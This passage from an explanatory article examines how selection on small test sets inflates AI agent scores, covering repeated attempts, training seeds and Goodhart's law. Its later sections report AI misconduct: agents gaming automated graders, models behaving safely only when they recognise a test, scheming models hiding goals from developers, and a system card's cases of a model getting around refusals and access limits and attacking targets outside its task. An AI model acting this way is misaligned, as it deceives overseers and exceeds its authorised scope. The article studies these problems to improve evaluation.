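| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Parallel sampling scores far higher than harness evolution in the middle column, but the two figures measure different things. Parallel sampling chooses among five attempts using the same tests that score it, so it succeeds whenever any of the five passes. Its 82.0% is therefore the success rate of a search with a perfect checker, while the 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt with the evolved harness. The last column is a fairer comparison because every method gets five attempts and the same checker. Harness evolution trails parallel sampling by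 only 3 points there.

The comparison without tests avoids this problem, and harness evolution still did worse. But parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, while an evolved harness needs only one. Harness evolution could therefore be worthwhile if the improved harness worked on new tasks.

To check this, the team divided the 89 tasks into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 63.3% with the original harness to 64.5% with the evolved one, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average gain was about zero. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

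Wang, Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the evidence is limited. The gain from harness evolution on the tasks used to tune the harness was also small, at about 2 points per attempt. If two harnesses get different results on one task in eight, their difference on 34 tasks has a standard error of 4 to 6 points for each model, even with two runs. The test rules out a large improvement but could easily have missed a gain of 3 points.

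*Beneath the Surface* reports somewhat more encouraging results. It applied four evolution methods to two harnesses on two benchmarks, then ran each of the 16 resulting agents eight times on every task. Success on the test tasks, which were not used in evolution, rose in 10 of the 16 cases. After adjusting for the sizes of the task sets, the average gain was about 1.6 points on test tasks and 2.8 on training tasks. Both figures come from new attempts made after selection, so they exclude the lucky attempts that helped a version get selected. On Terminal-Bench 2, one agent evolved by the method that Wang, Zhu and colleagues had used gained about 8 points on the test tasks. That run was allowed up to 20 generations instead of five rounds, which may explain the better result, though the test set had only 20 tasks.

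### Games where revising the harness helped

Harness scaling did much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. It was tested on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out both the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with harness scaling, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same action budget. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1.

The agents' records show how this happened. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare symbols pixel by pixel, and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

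On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, harness scaling raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These figures are the highest scores reached in 12 hours, so a method that makes more submissions has more chances at a lucky high score.

Neither experiment had held-out games, because the aim was to do well on each game individually. If the goal is to solve one particular problem, such as repairing a customer's broken program, and the check is reliable, it doesn't matter that success came after many failures. But the scores don't show how an evolved harness would perform on a game it had never played.

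### What governs the size of the bias

Hu and Tang tracked how much the champion's measured gain exceeded its real gain as their planned runs went on. The table shows the average overstatement, in points, under greedy acceptance.

| Selection items | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

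The size of the selection set had the greatest effect on the overstatement. Increasing it from 16 items to 64 roughly halved the overstatement, as expected, since standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Increasing it from 64 to 256 reduced the overstatement by a larger factor.

The number of candidates matters less, because the expected maximum grows slowly as candidates are added. With 16 validation items, GEPA's overstatement on TREC rose from about 20 points after 1,000 scored answers to 26.5 after 2,250, while on Banking77 it rose only from about 18 to 19. The extra search brought little or no real improvement on either task.

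Reusing the same items lets the overstatement build up over a run, but a champion whose score was inflated by luck is also harder for the next candidate to beat. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with 5.2 for changes accepted against an already selected champion. Drawing new items for every generation did not solve the problem in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. Compared with reusing items, the loop accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing new items, but three runs of each kind are too few to support a general conclusion.

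How much these errors matter depends on how much real improvement is available. Starting from a single sentence, the newer 4-billion-parameter model improved its held-out accuracy on TREC by 37 to 39 points with every size of selection set. Nearly all of that gain came in the first generation. Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from a competent instruction and GEPA from its own best program.

| Method and task | 16 selection items: measured gain | Held-out gain | 256 selection items: measured gain | Held-out gain |
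|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

An overstatement of 15 points would exaggerate a real gain of 37, but the loop would still have improved the agent. With a competent starting point and 16 items, the overstatement made up nearly all of the measured gain. Developers who have already tuned an agent by hand usually have a competent starting point, so they have more reason to run a held-out evaluation than those starting from scratch.

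Selection explains little of the gain in another campaign from *Scale and Selection*. The harness written for tabletop tasks succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts in a simulated kitchen. Two of four proposed changes were accepted, and they raised that to 37. Picking the best of four equally good harnesses on 100 cases would add at most about 5 points by luck, so most of the improvement must be real for those cases. However, the campaign had no held-out tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to the ten kitchen tasks used in the loop.

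## Whether repeated attempts can replace new tasks

A developer who has run out of new tasks can still run the chosen agent again on the old ones. New attempts require only computing time, and they remove part of the luck that helped the agent get chosen. They can't remove all of it, because the selection set may happen to contain many tasks that suit that agent, and the agent will have the same advantage when it repeats them.

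The company's checkpoint 14 had the best of 20 scores on 50 faults, and under the earlier assumptions that score is too high by about 5 points. If half the variance of the checkpoints' individual errors comes from luck in single attempts, and half from lasting differences in which faults each checkpoint can repair, then each source accounts for half the inflation. Running checkpoint 14 again on the same 50 faults would remove about 2.5 points, and only new faults would remove the rest.

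### Three levels of separation

A second test can differ from the selection set in its attempts, its instances or its tasks.

| What is new | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | The agent tries the 50 selection faults again | How often it repairs those 50 faults |
| Instances of known tasks | New faults in the same code repositories | How often it repairs faults in those repositories |
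| Tasks | Faults in repositories that had no part in development | How well it copes with unfamiliar repositories |

The coding tests in *Turbo Harness* are at the middle level. One of them has 50 training issues and 50 test issues from the same 25 Python repositories. The harness-editing model adapts the harness to each issue, partly because repositories have different workflows and testing conventions. A model that learned a repository's conventions in training can reuse them in the test. The results are therefore good evidence for a company that maintains its own code, but weaker evidence for one that takes on new customers' code. The robot harness study's ten separate tasks are at the third level.

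### The variance of a score

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of repairing each fault in one half of all faults and a 20% chance in the other half, so its average success rate is 50%. The chances all lie 0.3 from the average, which gives a between-instance variance of 0.3², or 0.09. The result of each attempt also varies, with a within-instance variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If the agent makes m attempts at each of n randomly drawn instances, the variance of its mean score is

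B/n + W/(nm),

where B is the between-instance variance and W the within-instance variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population.

| Instances | Attempts at each | Standard error for new instances | Standard error for these instances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
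| 50 | 5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 4.2 | 0 |
| 250 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

The second and fourth rows both use 250 attempts, but for a claim about new faults, 250 different faults give a much smaller error than 50 faults tried five times each. No number of attempts at the same 50 can bring that error below 4.2 points. The second term of the formula depends only on the total number of attempts, so for a fixed total, using more instances always reduces the error. In an example from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* with 400 attempts and B five times W, making 4 attempts at each of 100 items gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 attempts at each of 10 items. Once the developer has used every available instance, only repeats can reduce the error further.

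Repeated attempts help less when the agent is more consistent. The same paper measured the share of variance due to differences between questions, B/(B + W), mostly with 64 attempts per question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, the share ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Going from one attempt per question to five would reduce the standard error by a third in the first case and a tenth in the second. In *ContractBench* (2026), an agent benchmark, 87% of the 733 combinations of model and task gave identical results on every run, so repeats there add little.

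A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate instance. With five attempts at each of 50 faults, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 4.9. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* includes a formula that makes this mistake, although its later decomposition is correct. Miller warns against counting attempts this way because attempts at the same question aren't independent.

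Instances from the same repository aren't independent either. Suppose 0.05 of the 0.09 is variance between repositories and 0.04 is variance among faults within a repository. If the 50 faults come from ten repositories, with five in each, the variance for a claim about new repositories is 0.05/10 + 0.04/50 + 0.16/50, and the standard error is 9.5 points. For new faults in the same ten repositories, the first term drops out and the standard error is 6.3 points. Miller found large effects of this kind on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the standard error calculated without accounting for the grouping.

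### When only the frozen instances matter

Some claims are about a fixed set of instances. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. For such a claim, only the second term of the formula counts, so five attempts at each of the 50 faults give a standard error of 2.5 points.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests whether coding agents do better when a message tells them how many tokens they have left, compared with a placebo message about a log entry. Every condition uses the same 136 tasks and the same four random seeds, for 544 runs per condition. To test for an effect, the researchers shuffled the condition labels within each task 5,000 times. The resulting estimate applies only to those 136 tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026)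 states a similar limit. It replays finished benchmark records to find how small a subset would have led to the same decision, which doesn't estimate performance on future tasks.

A claim about a fixed set of instances requires repeating at least some of them. The spread of single attempts is enough to calculate the error for new instances, but it can't show how much a second attempt at the same instances would differ from the first. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating only some of the tasks. In its example, an evaluator wants the average result of five planned runs on each of 880 coding tasks, but can do only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the remaining runs probably wouldn't change the score much, so the confidence interval can be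 narrower.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals cover only the planned runs on the listed tasks, so they would be too narrow for a claim about new programming problems.

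Repeated attempts also measure reliability, which single attempts at new instances can't do. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs each pairing it tests 52 times on a single coding task, which is enough to describe the variation in detail, but only for that task.

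Published error bars often cover only the variation between reruns on the same questions. Lambert, for example, lists standard deviations between 0.22 and 1.48 points for eight benchmarks, measured from three runs of each of 14 models. Wang objects to using such figures as the only measure of noise because they leave out the effect of which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

### Comparing two agents on the same instances

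The earlier advantage of testing checkpoints on the same instances applies to any two agents, and its size can be calculated. For each instance, the developer records +1 if only the first agent succeeds, −1 if only the second succeeds, and 0 if they get the same result. The average of these numbers is the difference between the two scores. Their squares equal 1 on the share q of instances where the agents disagree, so if the true difference is d, the variance of the measured difference is

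(q − d²)/n.

Suppose two agents disagree on 20% of instances and the true difference in their success rates is 5 points. If both agents attempt the same 100 instances, the standard error of the difference is √((0.2 − 0.0025)/100), or 4.4 points. If each agent instead had its own 100 instances and a success rate near one half, the standard error would be about 7 points, and each agent would need about 250 instances to match the precision of the shared test. Even on the shared test, a 5-point difference is barely more than one standard error. About 320 shared instances would be needed for it to equal two standard errors.

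Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than in a single score. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the agents share, but not the luck in each agent's attempts. For example, two identical copies of the agent, with an 80% chance of success on some faults and 20% on the rest, would disagree on 32% of faults purely by luck. On 100 faults, their measured difference has a standard error of 5.7 points with one attempt per fault and 2.5 points with five. One attempt at each of 500 faults would also give 2.5 points, so here repeats are as good as new faults. If the agents had different strengths, part of their disagreement would recur on every attempt, and only more faults would average it out.

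Wang measured both kinds of noise across many pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, random variation in the models' answers usually mattered more than random variation in the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

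### Fifteen attempts at each terminal task

*Credit Where It Matters* combines new tasks with repeated attempts. In one of its four configurations, a model attempted 1,376 candidate terminal tasks four times each, and the researchers kept the 537 that it solved at least once but not every time. They trained on 483 of these and used the other 54 to choose a checkpoint. They reported results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which they had not used for training or checkpoint selection. The chosen checkpoint attempted each of these tasks 15 times, in three full rounds of five attempts.

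The paper's new training method, DepGPO, scored 25.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the three rounds. That standard deviation applies only to one fixed checkpoint on these 89 tasks, and the error for other terminal tasks is much larger. At a success rate of 25%, single attempts have a total variance of 0.19, and the spread between rounds suggests that about a quarter of it comes from chance differences between attempts at the same task. The formula then gives a standard error of about 4 points for new tasks. The second and third rounds hardly reduce this error, but with only 89 tasks in the benchmark, repeating them was the only way to reduce it at all.

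The standard method, GRPO, scored 11.1%. DepGPO's checkpoint had the higher success rate on 31 tasks, GRPO's had the higher rate on 5, and they tied on 53. If the two checkpoints were equally good, such an uneven split of the 36 tasks without a tie would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that DepGPO's checkpoint is better on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that DepGPO is the better training method.

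### Choosing and reporting on the same instances

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent recovery, relies only on new attempts rather than new tasks. It used 12 saved states from failed Terminal-Bench attempts, taken from the RecoveryBench benchmark. From each state, three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) tried three ways to recover: retrying, verifying the current result, or replacing the agent. Each combination of state, model and recovery action ran eight times, for a total of 864 attempts. The study used attempts 0 to 3 to choose the best action and attempts 4 to 7 to measure how often that action succeeded.

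The design is suited to finding the best action from a particular saved state, since the best action might differ between states. It gives much less information about other failures. Sol had the highest held-out success rate, 8.3%, when the choice of action was based on one attempt per action. With only 12 states, the standard error of that rate for new states could be as large as 8 percentage points, however many times the agent repeated each action.

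Xu and colleagues also show that repeatable choices can be poor. Some benchmarks report how often two independent sets of attempts select the same best action. With one attempt per action, Luna's selections agreed 85.4% of the time, but the selected actions succeeded in only 1.4% of the held-out attempts. Whenever the selections agreed, all three actions had failed in both sets and so tied for best. Many attempts failed because the model didn't follow the recovery protocol.

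Even without such ties, agreement can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners, on average, as two with rates of 20% and 10%. When Xu and colleagues selected models and actions by agreement, held-out success was 1.3%, compared with 6.5% when they selected by average outcome.

### How many different items a probe needs

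*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists the margins of error mentioned earlier for 36 and 500 items, along with those for two other probe sizes. Each margin is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50%.

| Items | Margin of error | Verma's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | A rough check, never a decision |
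| 100 | ±9.8 | Coarse comparison |
| 500 | ±4.4 | Choosing a checkpoint |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | Publishing small differences |

These margins assume that all the items are different. Running 36 items 14 times each takes 504 attempts, but with the earlier variances of 0.09 and 0.16, the margin for new items would be ±10.4 points, compared with ±4.4 for 504 different items.

The table also covers single scores rather than differences between checkpoints. If two checkpoints disagree on one item in eight, the margin for their difference is about ±3.1 points when both are scored on the same 500 items and ±6.2 points when each is scored on a separate set of 500.

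Adding more items doesn't protect against changes in the evaluation. Verma reports two evaluations of the same search agent, with 500 questions per data set, that gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%. That gap is too large to be sampling error. The agent ranked first in both evaluations, but Verma does not determine its true average.

### New training seeds

A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training seeds. If T is the variance between training runs and R is the number of runs, this variation adds T/R to the variance of the method's average score. Repeated tests of one checkpoint leave R at 1, so they can't reduce or estimate this term.

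Adding tasks doesn't average out luck in training either. Wang points out that a training seed can affect the answers to many questions together, whereas luck in single attempts is independent from one question to the next. A lucky training run can therefore raise the score across the whole test.

The size of this variation differs widely between studies. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve language models, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but the largest was 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing the seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than any tested change to the data or training recipe.

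Scores varied less with other methods. *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points, and no seed reversed the order of the two training methods it compared. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value extends from about half the measured value to six times it.

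This uncertainty matters less when the difference between methods is large. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents to develop machine-learning models, using three seeds for each of two reinforcement learning methods. The researchers tested every final checkpoint under the same conditions, without choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test score. The new method led by 20.8 points on tasks like those in training and by 5.0 points on less familiar ones. Each of its three runs beat every run of the older method on both sets of tasks. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model, so the results don't include variation from fine-tuning.

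Small differences can require many more runs. Verma calculates the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per method ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between training seeds. With Verma's σ of 5 points, each method needs 16 runs to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and nearly 100 for 2 points. With a σ of 1 point, four runs would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. The variation between checkpoints within one run, or between repeated tests of one checkpoint, is no substitute for σ in this formula.

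DepGPO's 14-point lead over GRPO comes from one trained checkpoint per method. If the standard deviation across training seeds (σ) were 2 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the seed would be an unlikely explanation for the lead. If σ were 7 points, that figure would be about 10, and the seed could account for much of the lead. The seed explanation is less likely because DepGPO beat GRPO by 4 to 15 points in all four of the study's configurations, which combined two models with two sources of training data.

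## Whether selection favours agents that only pass the test

Testing on new tasks can reveal that a checkpoint was selected because of a lucky score, but it may not reveal that an agent exploits a flaw in the test, because new tasks of the same kind share the flaw. The software company grades repairs with automated tests. Suppose one checkpoint has learned to write code that recognizes those tests and returns the expected answers without repairing anything. It will score well on the 50 selection faults and just as well on the 200 held-out faults.

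| Retest of the winner | If it was lucky | If it exploits the tests |
|---|---|---|
| New faults, same kind of automated tests | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Same repairs, read by engineers | Score stays about the same | Score falls |

The keyword playbooks in AgentSWE were an intermediate case. They fitted the visible task types rather than the grader, so held-out cases exposed them.

Both problems are forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) that separates them. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scorer is usually worse than its score suggests. Luck in a probe can cause this, but so can an accurate measure that only partly predicts the goal. For example, a coach who picks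 basketball players by height alone won't choose better by measuring them again, because height is only part of what makes a good player.

In "extremal" Goodhart, optimization pushes candidates out of the range where the measure and the goal were related. This is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in ordinary candidates. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the other two categories. In "causal" Goodhart, changing the measure may not change the goal, and in "adversarial" Goodhart, someone games the measure.

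### A DNA search in which the top score was a bad sign

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found a case where picking the highest-scoring program from a larger pool gave a worse result. Language-model agents wrote programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns where proteins called transcription factors attach. The programs were scored on a small proxy with 15 synthetic factors. Smith later ran many of them on a benchmark with 53 factors and real human DNA, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

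Some programs came from agents that had only one try and no feedback from earlier scores. Smith collected 114 of these using a long prompt that walks the agent through the scientific method, and 88 using a shorter prompt without those steps. Of the 88, 83 have benchmark scores. To simulate selection, Smith repeatedly drew a random group of programs written with the same prompt, kept the program with the highest proxy score and looked up its benchmark score. Larger groups gave better benchmark scores with the shorter prompt, until the scores levelled off, but worse ones with the long prompt.

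The difference came from a single program in the long-prompt pool, which had the highest proxy score, about 0.87, but did badly on the benchmark. Selecting the top scorer from a random group of 15 picks this program about one time in eight, while selecting from all 114 always picks it. The other pool, of 83 programs, had no such program. This doesn't show that the long prompt is more likely to produce bad winners. If either prompt produced one such program in every 114 on average, a pool of 83 would contain none nearly half the time.

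Agents that kept revising their programs gave stronger evidence of exploitation. In one run, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score climbed above 1.0. Smith also tested three existing systems that evolve code. Their final champions scored about 1.0 on the proxy, but either scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the benchmark or found no motifs in real data. Luck on 15 factors can't explain these failures.

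The program with the best benchmark score, 0.8819, came from a run whose proxy score never exceeded 0.8364. But 0.8819 is the highest score among the several hundred programs Smith had tested on the benchmark, so it is probably a little too high.

Selection was much safer when the probe was a sample of the real task. An earlier search used real data for 15 factors instead of synthetic data. The program it produced beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.039 on all 132 factors in another benchmark and by 0.040 on the 117 not used in the search.

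### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

In the normal model used earlier, adding candidates never makes the choice worse on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is very wrong. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and "strong" when it does harm.

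Suppose one in 100 of the company's candidate harnesses cheats the tests, scoring 95% while properly repairing only 30% of faults. The others each repair 60% and never score near 95%. A developer who tests one candidate gets an agent that repairs 59.7% of faults on average. Picking the top scorer lowers this average to 57.1% with ten candidates and to 41% with 100.

### A low misbehaviour rate can also be luck

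On a safety test, a lower score is usually better, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score tends to make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that each misbehave in 4% of cases, and tests each one on a separate set of 200 cases. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.04 × 0.96/200), or about 1.4 percentage points. By the formula κ(K) × e, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 2.1 points too low on average, so the developer should expect it to be about 2%, or four cases in 200.

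A bias of 2 points would hardly matter for a repair rate of 60%, but here it halves the apparent risk, from 4% to 2%. Over a million tasks, a customer would have 40,000 incidents instead of the expected 20,000.

Selection also weakens a release threshold. If the developer releases only models with a measured rate of 2% or less, a single checkpoint with a true rate of 4% has about a 10% chance of passing. With ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on 200 new cases would bring its chance of passing back to about 10%. Testing all ten on 2,000 cases each would also help, since the lowest measured rate would then average about 3.3%.

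If the developer chose the checkpoint by its repair rate and never looked at the safety results, the checkpoint's safety score would be unbiased, provided that luck on the two tests is unrelated.

New cases won't help if the agent behaves well only when it recognizes a safety test. It will recognize the new cases too, and its measured rate of unsafe behavior will again be 0%. The developer then needs a test that the agent can't tell apart from real work, or records of what the agent does in real use.

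### Choosing with a detector and training against it

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A developer with a test for misalignment can train a model to pass it, or use the test only after training ends and discard any model that fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that discarding failures is a good idea and that training models to pass the test is doomed.

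MacDermott models a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models trained using randomly chosen ideas, nine of the ten aligned models pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps the first model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of an aligned model.

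Training against the test probably leaves the chance that the model is aligned at 10%. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes, so training can teach the model to pass without changing its goals. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is an intuition about how training behaves.

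In *The Little Scientist*, choosing alone was enough to pick a bad program because Smith's simulation took the highest score in the pool, which favours the most extreme errors. This doesn't conflict with MacDermott's case, where the developer stops at the first model that passes a fixed threshold, so the share of bad models among those that pass stays the same however many fail. With a threshold of 0.80, Smith's simulation would probably have let through dozens of ordinary programs along with the faulty one.

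MacDermott lists other limits. Developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is partway towards training on them. And if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

One comment on the post objects that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the test's errors are independent between runs, the developer will eventually get a pass either way, so discarding failures leaves the overall chance of alignment at 10%. A pass on the first run would still mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after one failure would mean 10%, and after two failures about 1%. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know how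 many earlier versions failed.

A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test is sometimes the better choice. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test can lower the last ratio but improve the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, and discarding the models that fail multiplies them by 9, so 50% of the remaining models are aligned. Suppose training on the test made the test useless. The developer would still be better off if the training raised the share of aligned models to 60%, but worse off if it raised the share only to 20%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on proxies for good behaviour can help produce it.

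Discarding models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. At the reply's hypothetical $10 billion per run, that would cost about $56 billion. The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to drop.

The dispute is about whether training against a detector changes a model's goals or only hides them. MacDermott and the longer reply both rely on assumed numbers, so neither shows how often each happens.

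### Assessing the whole training run

In July 2026, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, proposed that outside assessors examine training runs as well as finished models. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals and hides this from its developers. To escape detection, a scheming model must misbehave only when it is safe to do so, and its reasoning must be hard to interpret.

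Apollo Research argues that both conditions are more likely at the end of training. A model that is new to scheming would probably have to work through the plan in its written reasoning, and would sometimes misjudge when it was being watched. Further training would penalize the clumsy attempts, and pressure to keep reasoning short could remove the plan from the written reasoning. In its proposal, Apollo puts the chance of this pattern at roughly 50% or more and describes its claims as uncertain.

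The assessors would have three levels of access:

- *Checkpoint evaluations* test versions saved during training.
- *Data inspections* examine the training examples, the tasks and the agent's attempts at them.
- *Process reviews* record what the developer saw going wrong and what it changed in response.

Process reviews bear most directly on selection. Suppose a developer finds alarming reasoning in a checkpoint, adds training examples with reasoning that looks better, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each change may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained against its own monitoring. Testing the final model can't show how many rounds took place.

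One objection to the proposal is that only the released model can do harm, so its history is irrelevant. Apollo Research accepts this for behaviour that is easy to test, such as using slurs, but not for behaviour that a model may hide. Another objection is that training data and methods are valuable secrets. Assessors could work on the developer's computers, with limits on how much data leaves them. But a key algorithm can fit in a few sentences, in which case only a confidentiality agreement protects it.

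The hardest objection is that the science is immature. Apollo Research says no one has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, and no one knows how much intervention by developers is too much. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption. If assessors report problems while training continues, their tests become further probes that guide development, so they would need to keep some tests back for the finished model.

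### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how several safety tests relate to training. The table gives failure rates at the highest reasoning setting, without the external safeguards OpenAI uses in deployment.

| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% | Test built after training |
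| Tried to get around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% | Test built after training |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | No training tasks built to target the test, but training penalized cheating elsewhere |

OpenAI also held back some of the models that generate jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model give harmful help) from producing training data. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from one of these held-back models. On September 9, six days after first publishing the card, OpenAI added its explanation of which alignment tests came after training.

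A test built after training can't have guided that training, but developers could still have used it to choose among finished versions. The card's alignment section doesn't state whether OpenAI did this, or how many versions it compared. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, but its account of internal deployment doesn't name them or state how many versions failed.

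Luck in selection probably doesn't explain one of the larger results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had picked the best of ten versions that all misbehaved at Sol's rate, and flags were independent, the lowest count would have averaged about 60.

It is harder to rule out that Astra behaved better because it recognized the test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests even if it weren't aligned.

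One of the outside tests in the card gave a less reassuring result than OpenAI's planted target. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Even so, the absence of attacks on OpenAI's planted target poorly predicted the result of a different test of the same aim.

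Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

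These tests clearly influenced the final judgement, but it is unclear from the reported statements whether the tests also guided training. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. If OpenAI trained a new version without using the failed tests and then ran them again, it did roughly what MacDermott recommends, but if it adjusted the model until it passed those tests, their results are weaker evidence.

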